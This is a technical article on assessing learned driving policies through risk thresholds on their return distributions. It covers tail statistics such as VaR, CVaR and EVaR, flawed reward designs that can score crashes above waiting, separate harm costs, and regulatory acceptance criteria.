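# Judging learned driving policies by a risk threshold on their return distribution

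## What is tested: policies, returns and thresholds

A learned driving policy is a rule, in practice a trained neural network, that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next. Engineers do not write the rule out, so assessors cannot judge its safety by reading it. They can instead run the policy many times, in simulation or on the road, and score each run with a single number called the return. Returns vary because traffic differs from run to run, and the return distribution describes how likely different returns are. A risk threshold sets a limit on the bad end of this distribution, so a policy passes if its worst runs are rare enough or mild enough.

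The return and its distribution come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The statistics for describing the worst returns come from finance, and roboticists later adopted them. Safety engineers contribute views on the harder question of how much risk people should accept.

### The policy

A policy is a function π that takes the current state s and gives an action a. States and actions vary a good deal between systems. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained policies for a simulated 12-metre truck that must cross a junction and give way to cross traffic. The state lists the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every other vehicle its sensors detect within 200 metres. Once a second the policy picks one of three actions (stop, cruise or go), and a conventional speed controller turns the choice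 into acceleration or braking. In other systems, the network takes camera images and outputs a planned path.

Safety standards use the term "driving policy" more loosely. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions at the vehicle level", which covers both handwritten rulebooks and trained networks. The narrower sense, a trained network, is the relevant one for a test on returns.

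Developers train such networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record human driving and adjust the network until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the human did. This method needs no score, but the recordings contain few crashes or near-crashes, and a network that drifts slightly off the human's line may soon face situations that no recording covers. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a score after each step. Training adjusts it to raise the expected total score. Hoel and colleagues trained each of their networks this way for three million steps. Developers can also train a network by imitation first and then refine it with reinforcement learning.

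The test works the same way however the policy was trained. It requires a scoring rule and a policy whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout the runs. The scoring rule need not have been used in training. Training purely by imitation uses no scoring rule, so the assessor has to supply one for policies trained that way.

### Episodes, rewards and returns

An episode is one bounded stretch of driving, such as a junction crossing or a whole trip. A rollout is one episode actually run with the policy under test. At each time step t the scoring rule gives a reward r_t, which is higher when the step went better, and the return is the sum

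$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t ,$$

where T is the last step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all steps count equally; below 1, later rewards count for less.

The truck's episode begins 200 metres before the junction and ends when the truck has crossed, when it collides, or after 100 one-second steps. The reward is 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision. Passing too close to another vehicle also gives −10 but does not end the episode, and every other step gives 0. Hoel and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95. The rewards themselves don't depend on time, but discounting makes later ones worth less. A crossing reward 16 steps ahead is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁶, or about 4.4, and one 24 steps ahead is worth about 2.9. The choice of γ therefore determines how many seconds of waiting balance a given chance of a collision, which is one reason to check a return before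 trusting it as a measure of harm.

The same policy gets different returns on different rollouts because the traffic is partly random. In the truck's simulation, cars enter at random times, and obstructions hide them until late. Each car has its own desired speed between 10 and 15 m/s, and some turn right while others go straight. Of two rollouts that look identical from the cab, one can end in a safe crossing and the other in a crash. Some policies also choose among actions at random, and on a real road sensor noise adds further variation.

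Engineers call this kind of chance aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. To create it, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the crossing cars in stages from 15 m/s, the limit during training, to 25 m/s. Collisions rose sharply when the policy drove without a check on epistemic uncertainty. A return distribution therefore describes a fixed policy under stated driving conditions, and it gives no information about fast cars if those conditions don't include them.

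### Two policies at a blind junction

The usual summary of a return distribution is its mean, and standard reinforcement learning maximises exactly that. An invented example shows the trouble. Two policies have to cross a junction where a building hides the cross traffic. Policy A creeps forward; it returns 8 on a clean crossing and crashes once in 10,000 crossings. Policy B goes in faster, returns 9 on a clean crossing and crashes once in 1,000. A crash returns −1000 for either of them. The means are

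$$\text{A: } 0.9999\times 8+0.0001\times(-1000)=7.8992\approx 7.90$$

$$\text{B: } 0.999\times 9+0.001\times(-1000)=7.991\approx 7.99$$

A developer who chooses the policy with the higher average return will choose B, which crashes ten times as often as A. Over a million crossings, the expected number of crashes is 1,000 for B and 100 for A, but the extra point that B earns on almost every crossing outweighs the additional 900 crashes. The two averages are equal at a crash penalty of about −1,102, and a heavier penalty would reverse the order, so the choice between the policies depends on the penalty set in the reward function.

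In sparse traffic, the policy that Hoel and colleagues trained to maximise the mean return drove the simulated truck through the junction at full speed whenever no crossing vehicle was in view, and it collided in 10.8% of test episodes. A policy that they trained on the worse half of the return distribution slowed down before the hidden stretch and collided in 0.1%, but its crossings took 24.0 seconds on average instead of 15.8. By a rough calculation from these figures, which leaves out the penalties for near misses, the fast policy still has the higher mean discounted return, about 3.5 compared with 2.9 for the slow one.

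The collision rates don't indicate how often cars would collide at real junctions, because the researchers made the simulated cars ignore the truck to bring out differences between policies. In one example where the fast policy crashed, its network's estimate of the return distribution had put a small probability, under 10%, on a negative return, but taking the mean hid this risk.

### Describing the bad end

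The cumulative distribution function gives the probability that an episode returns g or less:

$$F(g)=P(G\le g).$$

For policy A it is 0 below −1000, then 0.0001 up to 8, and 1 from 8 onwards. Read in the other direction, the same function yields quantiles:

$$F^{-1}(u)=\min\{g: F(g)\ge u\}.$$

The u-quantile is the smallest return g such that at least a share u of episodes return g or less.

To look at the tail one picks a tail fraction α, the share of worst episodes that the statistic considers; α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of that share:

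$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G)=F^{-1}(\alpha).$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean. An exceedance probability starts from the other end. It fixes a level of harm and asks how often an episode is worse. If a return below g₀ stands for that level, then

$$p(g_0)=P(G<g_0).$$

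If an assessor keeps a separate harm cost H, which counts only harm and weights it by severity, they use P(H > h) instead.

Suppose an assessor runs 100 rollouts of a policy and the five lowest returns are −1000, 2, 5, 6 and 7. With α = 0.05, the estimated VaR is 7 and the estimated CVaR, the average of those five returns, is −196. The estimated probability of a return below 0 is 1 in 100. Because these statistics describe the same runs so differently, the assessor must decide which one to limit before setting the risk threshold. The threshold is the value that the chosen statistic must meet, for instance CVaR₀.₀₅(G) ≥ c or p(g₀) ≤ p_max.

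Much of the literature defines these statistics on losses instead of returns, so higher values are worse. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), for example, the VaR is the (1 − ε)-quantile of a predicted risk level, and the CVaR is the average over the right-hand tail. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), on a controller for obstacle avoidance, uses the subscript 1 − ε for a CVaR whose tail holds the fraction ε. A level of 0.95 in that notation and a tail fraction of 0.05 on returns both refer to the same worst 5% of outcomes.

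### Passing a policy and accepting an action

A threshold can apply to a whole policy or to a single action. Before release, an assessor can run many episodes, compute the statistic over all of them and give one verdict. While driving, a vehicle can check each action the policy proposes and reject those that look too risky.

Hoel and colleagues built a check of this second sort by limiting the variance of the estimated return. When the variance for the proposed action exceeds the limit, a backup policy stops the truck before the junction if it can still stop in time. In one dense-traffic scene, an approaching car has slowed down behind another that turned off, and the network's estimates favour "go" because they treat this car as likely to turn off too. But a small part of the estimated distribution is negative and the variance is 12.0, so any lower limit makes the truck wait. Across the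 whole dense-traffic test, the truck collided in 1.7% of episodes and took 33.0 seconds to cross when there was no limit. With the standard deviation limited to 2.0, it collided in 0.2% and took 39.2 seconds. With a limit of 1.0, the collision rate fell to 0.0% and the crossing time rose to 61.2 seconds.

Tail statistics are also used at this level. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026), the planner computes a safety margin for each candidate path under each of a set of predicted movements of the surrounding road users, then calculates the lower-tail CVaR of each path's margins. This is the usual CVaR formula, but the distribution covers one path over the next few moments, so it does not directly show how the policy performs over thousands of episodes.

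An action-level threshold can be hard to choose. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests several thresholds for a verifier that accepts or rejects driving proposals, using 34 simulated routes. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.43 cut collisions from six to two (0.176 to 0.059 per route). Raising it to 0.60 cut them to one (0.029 per route), but eight routes then ran out of time instead of two. These collision counts are so small that they are weak evidence for any exact setting.

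A policy can fail to meet the threshold even if the check accepts every action it takes. If each accepted action carries an independent 0.1% chance of a crash, an episode with 20 such actions carries a chance of almost 2%. The check also relies on the vehicle's own predictions, which may be wrong in the same situations where the policy goes wrong, whereas a test of the whole policy can count actual outcomes. An assessor should therefore treat the check and the backup manoeuvre as part of the policy and score the combination. A developer who trained a policy to maximise CVaR still has to find out whether its CVaR meets the threshold.

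### How much risk is acceptable

A limit on a return isn't justified until someone connects it to a level of risk that people accept. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the given context according to society's valid moral concepts. An acceptance criterion, fixed before testing, specifies how much risk is tolerable, such as one accident per given number of kilometres. A validation target is the measurable result that shows the criterion is met, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes the target as an amount of testing effort, in hours or representative miles.

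At the blind junction, a criterion might be at most one crash in 5,000 crossings. Policy A meets it and policy B does not, but an assessor cannot know the true crash rates from a finite number of rollouts. The validation target therefore has to specify how many rollouts to run, how many crashes to allow among them, and an error probability δ, which is the allowed chance that the test passes a policy that does not meet the criterion.

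The criterion applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has taken every planned safety measure. Some always remains. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody can foresee everything that will happen in open traffic, so both the requirements and the testing are incomplete. They also distinguish global criteria, which apply to the vehicle's aggregate record in its operating environment, from scenario-based criteria, which apply to particular situations. A threshold for the blind junction is scenario-based, while one for whole trips, sampled as they occur in service, is closer to a global criterion.

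Any such criterion holds only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system may drive. The ODD also affects the return distribution, because the same policy has a different distribution when the mix of night driving or rain changes.

For a long time, carmakers did not write down what level of risk was acceptable. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, prescribes safety measures without stating the risk acceptance criteria behind them. For driver assistance, the reference was a human who could overrule the system. Without a human driver, the manufacturer has to state the criterion explicitly.

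The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Under it, the manufacturer defines acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them to evaluate the residual risk for the operational design domain (ODD). The Commission counts a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative figure and lets manufacturers argue for other metrics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but did not change these provisions.

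Converting a figure per hour into a figure per episode requires further assumptions. At 20 blind junctions an hour, policy A would crash once in 500 hours. If one crash in a hundred were fatal, even this policy, the safer of the two invented ones, would cause one death in 50,000 hours, 200 times the Commission's indicative figure.

### The order of the work

An assessor starts with the score and checks that a lower return means more harm. The assessor then sets the threshold by choosing a tail statistic and a limit before any results are in, so that the results cannot influence the choice. Next, the assessor estimates the return distribution, with a stated confidence. The estimate can come from ordinary rollouts, from simulation that steers towards rare crashes, from recorded drives of another policy, or from a distributional critic, a network that predicts the return distribution from a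 given state and action. Finally, the assessor makes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor has to show in it why the estimated returns support a claim about the safety of people on the road.

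## Checking that the return measures harm

A threshold on the worst returns limits danger only if the dangerous episodes are the ones with the worst returns. Developers usually choose a reward because it helps a network learn, and such a reward can score a crash higher than a safe wait. An assessor who wants to reuse the training reward has to check it first. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving.

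A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault: it rewards behaviour instead of outcomes, ranks drives or tolerates risk in a way people would reject, or has loopholes that show up in how trained policies drive. The other four checks cover warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete specification.

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications in detail, and only one fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination rules and time step. An assessor needs all four because each changes the return. Eight teams explained how they chose their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms until the trained policy drove satisfactorily. A crash penalty chosen this way is a value that helped one algorithm learn, and it may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

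### Reward shaping

In reward shaping, a designer rewards behaviour that seems helpful, in addition to rewarding outcomes. Shaping is very tempting in driving because a learner that waits minutes for the outcome of a trip cannot easily tell which actions mattered. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping and thought two more arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to keep to the centre of the lane, overtake or steer straight.

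Such habits usually go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes lowers the score of a car that moves over to keep clear of an erratic pedestrian. One of the highway rewards subtracts 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision, so forty lane changes lower the return as much as a collision does. It also adds 0.5 for each overtaking manoeuvre, so twenty of them offset a collision.

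Some forms of shaping guarantee policy invariance, meaning that the same policies are optimal with and without the added rewards. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail had this guarantee or a description that separated the shaping from the true reward. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only which policies are best on average. Shaping can still change how episodes from different starting points rank by return, so an assessor interested in the worst 5% of episodes should remove the shaping terms before scoring.

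### Crashing, staying put and arriving

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues used this to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They presumed that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task a collision seemed impossible), and seven of the nine gave the drive that ended in a crash the higher return.

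The table shows five of the nine, along with the return for a successful trip. Knox and colleagues calculated the returns without discounting and had to assume some speeds and route lengths.

| Task the reward was written for | Crash halfway | Stay put | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
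| Town driving, first reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, second reward | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the first crash, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only that value fits the rest of its calculation.)

These rankings strongly affect a test on the tail of the return distribution. With the roundabout reward, the worst returns would come from cars that waited until time ran out. A car that crashed halfway would score fairly well, so a limit on the worst 5% of returns would mostly restrict waiting.

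The two rewards that rank the drives correctly can still accept too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. This is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying put have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{stay}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},\qquad p=\frac{G_{\text{stay}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}}-G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

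For the junction reward, p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835, so driving has the higher expected return even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. There are p/(1 − p) successful trips per crash. Counting the trip that ends in the crash as half a trip, the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the route length, or 0.11 km for a route of 0.02 km. The reward for driving among pedestrians has p ≈ 0.962 and a route of 0.04 km, which gives 1.02 km per collision.

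For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the police-reported rate for American drivers of that age by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply, and police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

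An assessor scores a policy that has finished learning, so the assessor can use whatever crash penalty the harm deserves. A developer might object that a heavy penalty stops a network from learning, because an unskilled policy scores best by not moving and soon settles on that. For this training problem, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better initial policy, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

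### The blind junction again

The same check works on the invented junction. Suppose staying put returns 0, a clean crossing returns 9 and a crash returns −1000. If q is the probability of a crash, the two options have equal expected returns when

$$0=9(1-q)-1000q,\qquad q=\frac{9}{1009}\approx 0.0089.$$

Crossing therefore scores better than waiting even when almost one crossing in 112 ends in a crash. The acceptance criterion suggested earlier for this junction was one crash in 5,000 crossings. For crossing and waiting to score equally at that rate, the crash penalty would have to be 9 × 4,999 = 44,991.

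With that penalty, the mean return falls to −36.0 for policy B and to about 3.5 for the safer policy A, which now ranks first. But the heavier penalty corrects only the weight of a crash relative to a crossing, and the return can still fail to reflect harm in other ways.

### Four ways a return hides harm

The reward for progress can offset the penalty for a collision. The first town-driving reward in the table gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving 0.02 millimetres. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a collision penalty of up to 20 but caps it at half the reward earned so far in the episode, so a car that crashes before making any progress loses nothing.

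Discounting shrinks late crashes. The second town-driving reward takes off 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and uses a discount factor of 0.9 for every tenth of a second. Ten seconds into the drive, the penalty has shrunk to

$$100\times 0.9^{100}\approx 0.0027.$$

A more common discount factor of 0.99 leaves 36.6 points after ten seconds but only 0.24 after a minute. Discounting helps networks learn, and it can make sense in planning. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, the planner divides the crash penalty by the number of steps until the predicted crash, on the grounds that crashes further ahead are less likely to happen. This reasoning does not apply to a finished rollout, where the crash has already happened and is no less harmful for coming late in the trip.

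When a crash ends the episode, it also stops further penalties, so crashing can score better than waiting. Suppose a reward subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 50 for a crash, and an obstacle blocks the road. A car that waits for two minutes scores −120, while a car that drives into the obstacle after ten seconds scores −60. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this case as a consequence of adding up badly formulated objectives.

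Even the time limit affects how often a policy can crash and still have a better average return than staying put. The junction reward in the table has a 20-second limit, so staying put loses 1 point. The same task with obstructed views allows 60 seconds, so staying put loses 3. With everything else unchanged, the break-even crash rate rises from about one in six attempts to about one in three. Stopping at the first contact also leaves out whatever follows, such as a second impact when the first pushes the car into another lane.

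Abouelazm and colleagues point out in their review that the simplest and most common safety reward gives a low-speed bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They recommend making the penalty depend on severity and on who was hit. One formula they discuss multiplies a constant by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed of the automated vehicle in metres per second. The penalty for an impact at 15 m/s is then about fifty times the penalty for one at 2 m/s. But because the formula uses the vehicle's own speed, it gives the smallest possible penalty when the vehicle stops in the middle of a junction and a lorry hits it.

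### Reward designs of 2025 and 2026

Flat penalties are still common. *CaRL* (2025) subtracts 1.0 for any collision or for running a red light, and either one ends the episode. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a constant crash penalty to terms for progress, speed and lane position. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large constant so that avoiding collisions outweighs every other objective during learning. A large enough constant keeps progress from offsetting danger, but the penalty is still the same for a scrape as for a death.

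*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) also uses a large constant crash penalty, but reports that the policy learned to drive safely with the penalty at zero, as long as rewards stopped after a collision. A reward can evidently train a policy well and still be a poor measure of harm. Each step's reward in that design is between 0 and 1. With the crash penalty at zero, a car that averages 0.9 over 900 steps and then crashes would have a return of 810, while a slower car that averages 0.7 over 1,000 steps and arrives unharmed would have a return of 700.

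*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) handles the timing of crashes better. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision anywhere in a stretch replaces that stretch's whole return with −5. Progress within the stretch therefore cannot offset the crash, and a crash at the end gives the same return as one at the start. However, leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre also gives −5. Adding up the returns over a whole trip would also again let earlier progress make up for a crash.

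Some designs now take severity into account. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a collision penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At C = 0.1 and 10 m/s, the penalty is 0.2, less than the 0.25 reward for reaching one waypoint. The car may also drive on afterwards, because a collision ends its run only if C is at least 0.5. Sisask and colleagues randomised C to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver, which is a good reason to vary it in training, but an assessor would have to fix it for a test.

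*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two networks with the same architecture that were trained with different rewards. The collision coefficient is 0.5 in one reward and 3.0 in the other, so the two networks' returns do not measure harm on the same scale.

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) addressed several known faults at once. Their crash penalty rises with speed from 25 to 50 points, a separate term penalises risky distances and approach speeds before any crash, and running out of time carries no penalty. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, the policy trained on the full reward collided in 19.6% of test episodes in the lightest traffic and 38.8% in the densest. A policy trained only on progress and traffic rules collided in 42.5% and 61.9%.

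The improved reward would still fail the indifference check. Reaching the goal earns up to 50 points, and a crash at top speed loses 50. If we count only these final rewards and score staying put as 0, driving has the same expected return as staying put when the crash probability is one half. The published weights also deduct 0.125 points per step from a stationary car for deviating from the desired speed, so waiting for 400 steps loses as many points as a top-speed crash. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) gives 200 points for reaching the goal and deducts 500 per collision. By the same rough calculation, driving and staying put are then equal at two crashes in seven trips.

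Two designs from 2025 come closer to measuring harm separately. *How to Brake?* (2025) has one term for harm, which grows with the relative speed of the colliding vehicles, and another for collision risk. Using relative speed handles the cases of the stationary car and the lorry, but the design then adds both terms to a penalty for jerky driving and a bonus for finishing safely. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) keeps the reward as a list of five numbers instead of a sum. Four of them describe driving style, but the fifth still combines collisions with navigation, lane keeping and speed. A critic trained on any of these combined rewards would predict the combination, so its predictions would have the same faults.

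### A separate harm cost

The remedy is to give harm a score of its own. For each rollout, the assessor records every impact and estimates how badly it would hurt each person involved:

$$H=\sum_{j}\sum_{s} w_s\,P(s\mid \text{impact on person } j).$$

Here s runs over the levels of injury, w_s is the weight of each level, and P is the probability of an injury at that level given the impact speed and the kind of road user. The probabilities are needed because a driving simulator normally outputs contacts and speeds, not injuries. A higher H is worse, unlike a higher return.

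Suppose a minor injury has a weight of 1, a serious injury 20 and a death 200. If a car hits a pedestrian at high speed, with a 10% chance of death, a 50% chance of serious injury and a 40% chance of minor injury, the harm cost is 20 + 10 + 0.4 = 30.4. A parking scrape with a 2% chance of one minor injury has a harm cost of 0.02. A flat penalty would give both episodes the same score, although their expected harm differs by a factor of about 1,500.

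The harm cost has no discount factor and excludes progress and comfort. The simulation continues after the first contact until everyone involved has come to rest. Property damage also needs to be recorded separately. Knox and colleagues suggest dividing the usual collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs to the vehicle itself, partly to avoid counting the repairs twice.

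A parked car scores zero for harm, so the harm score cannot be the only requirement. The assessor also reports progress, such as the share of trips completed and the average delay, and may set a minimum standard for each. A policy must then be both safe enough and useful enough, and faster trips cannot make up for extra injuries.

Near misses should also be reported separately from collisions. In the truck simulation of Hoel and colleagues, passing too close to a vehicle cost 10 points, the same as a collision. Before discounting, three near misses followed by a successful crossing would total −20, compared with −10 for a crash. A tail statistic on that return would rank the harmless episode as worse than the crash.

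### Objections to the harm cost

People disagree about the weights. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and they expect values to differ between regions. Using a flat penalty is also a choice of weights, because it gives every injury the same weight. The assessor can at least show when the disagreement matters. Suppose that over the same number of trips one policy causes two deaths and ten serious injuries, and another causes one death and forty serious injuries. The first does less harm only if a death counts as fewer than 30 serious injuries. If all the weights that people seriously propose are on the same side of 30, the disagreement doesn't affect which policy is judged less harmful.

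Another option is to rank the outcomes, comparing deaths first, then serious injuries, and so on. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues discuss such orderings as an alternative to weights in driving rewards. They note that a strict order cannot treat two objectives as equally important, and that the method they reviewed needs a manually tuned threshold for each objective. In the example, a strict order would favour the policy with one death no matter how many serious injuries it caused.

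Money can serve as a common unit, and governments already use it as one. Knox and colleagues cite the value of a statistical life, which agencies use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against costs. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues suggest that with a reward in dollars, designers wouldn't have to invent weights, though they knew of no driving system trained on one. But a dollar reward can again let progress offset harm. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, one death equals 580,000 hours, and a policy that saves a minute per trip would make up for a death after about 35 million trips. An assessor can avoid this by using money only to compare injuries with one another and leaving the value of time out of the harm cost.

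The hardest objection is that most sets of rollouts will contain no serious injuries, because they are so rare. Researchers can count near misses instead, usually by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues prefer it to measures of distance because a short time to collision means a vehicle must act at once. That makes it a sensible training signal, but it doesn't show how many near misses end in injury.

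A car that closes on a stationary queue at 10 m/s from 15 metres away has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The figure is the same whether the car is braking hard enough to stop in time or has not detected the queue. At the blind junction, two cars may come into view of each other so late that they crash almost immediately, so a policy with few near misses could still have many crashes. Near misses are useful for finding situations that need more rollouts, but converting them into expected harm requires first measuring how often they lead to injuries under the same driving conditions.

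## Choosing the tail statistic and setting the threshold

Once harm has its own score, the assessor must choose which statistic of that score to limit and where to set the limit. The choice of statistic alone can reverse a verdict. The simplest example uses the original return for the two policies at the blind junction. A crash scores −1000, and a clean crossing scores 8 for the cautious policy A and 9 for the faster policy B.

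| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.90 | 7.99 | B |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 8 | 9 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 5.98 | −11.2 | A |
| Entropic value at risk, α = 0.05 | −393 | −529 | A |
| Probability of a return below 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | A |

### What each statistic leaves out

The mean again favours B because its faster crossings outweigh its additional crashes. The VaR also favours B, but both policies crash on far fewer than 5% of crossings, so the edge of the worst 5% falls among crossings without a crash, and the VaR would be the same even if a crash scored −1,000,000.

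With a smaller α, the crashes do affect the VaR. Apart from borderline cases, requiring a VaR of at least g₀ is the same as requiring that the probability of a return below g₀ be at most α. At α = 0.0002 and g₀ = 0, A passes and B fails. At α = 0.05, a policy that crashes on one crossing in 21 would pass the same test.

The CVaR includes the crashes whatever the tail fraction. For B, the worst 5% of crossings consist of the 0.1% that end in a crash and another 4.9% that are clean:

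$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}=\frac{0.001\times(-1000)+0.049\times 9}{0.05}\approx -11.2 .$$

The same calculation gives 5.98 for A. A CVaR combines how often crashes happen with how bad they are, so the same value can result from many scrapes or a few deaths.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) gives extreme outcomes much more weight. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, define it for a loss X, where higher is worse, as

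$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf_{z>0}\frac{1}{z}\ln\!\left(\frac{E[e^{zX}]}{\alpha}\right).$$

For a return G, one sets X = −G and reverses the sign of the result. At any α, the EVaR is then never higher than the CVaR, which is never higher than the VaR. However, an EVaR is hard to relate to a crash rate. If policy A crashed once in a million crossings instead of once in 10,000, its EVaR would improve only from −393 to about −252.

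An exceedance probability is the easiest of the five statistics to interpret, since 0.0001 means that one episode in 10,000 exceeds the chosen level of harm. It doesn't depend on how far an episode exceeds that level, so a crash that kills one person counts the same as one that kills five. An assessor can partly correct for this by setting several levels of harm, each with its own probability limit.

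### Coherence

Akella and colleagues take from finance a list of four properties that a sensible measure of risk φ should have. A measure with all four is called coherent. For losses X and Y, they are:

- Translation invariance: φ(X + c) = φ(X) + c. A fixed extra loss raises the risk by that amount.
- Subadditivity: φ(X + Y) ≤ φ(X) + φ(Y). Combining two losses never creates more risk than the two have separately.
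- Monotonicity: if X is never greater than Y, then φ(X) ≤ φ(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: φ(λX) = λφ(X) for λ ≥ 0. Doubling every loss doubles the risk.

CVaR and EVaR are coherent. The mean is too, so coherence alone does not make a statistic sensitive to the tail. VaR is not coherent because it can violate subadditivity. An exceedance probability is not coherent either, because it is not measured in the units of the loss.

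Subadditivity matters in driving because assessors test short episodes and then make claims about whole trips. Suppose a trip has two junctions, each with an independent 4% chance of a crash that causes one unit of harm. At α = 0.05, the VaR of the harm is 0 at each junction. The chance of at least one crash on the trip is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the VaR for the trip is 1. A policy could therefore meet a VaR limit of zero at every junction and exceed it over the trip. The CVaR is 0.8 at each junction and about 1.03 for the trip, which is below the sum of 1.6. The sum of the CVaRs of the parts is always an upper bound on the CVaR of the whole.

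When an exceedance probability refers to an event, such as a serious injury, the probability for a whole trip is also at most the sum of the probabilities for its parts. This bound does not hold for a limit on total harm, because two minor injuries can together exceed a limit that neither exceeds alone.

Monotonicity rules out variance as a pass criterion. The variance of the return rises when some crossings go unusually well, so a policy could fail because its best crossings improved. A variance limit can still provide a useful warning during driving, as it did for Hoel and colleagues' truck.

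Akella and colleagues also state a theorem that, under a technical condition, a coherent measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was originally. At α = 0.05 the factor is 20, so the worst distribution in the set raises policy A's crash probability from 0.0001 to 0.002 and lowers its mean return to 8 − 1008 × 0.002 ≈ 5.98. The set for EVaR allows much larger changes, and its worst distribution raises A's crash probability to about 0.4.

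A CVaR limit therefore leaves some margin for traffic worse than the traffic in the test. The margin covers only the kinds of crash that can happen under the test conditions, because multiplying a crash's probability by twenty has no effect if that probability is zero.

### How a tail average dilutes rare crashes

Suppose a clean crossing returns 8 and a crash has probability q, which is no greater than α. The CVaR is then

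$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=8-1008\,\frac{q}{\alpha}.$$

Requiring a CVaR of at least 0 at α = 0.05 means that the worst 5% of crossings must have an average return of at least 0. This still allows any crash probability up to 0.4/1008, or about one in 2,500. At that rate, the tail contains 125 clean crossings for each crash, and their returns of 8 each offset the 1,000 points lost in the crash.

A smaller tail contains fewer clean crossings. At α = 0.001, policy A's tail has nine clean crossings for each crash, and its CVaR is about −93. At α = 0.0001, the tail contains only crashes, and the CVaR is −1000.

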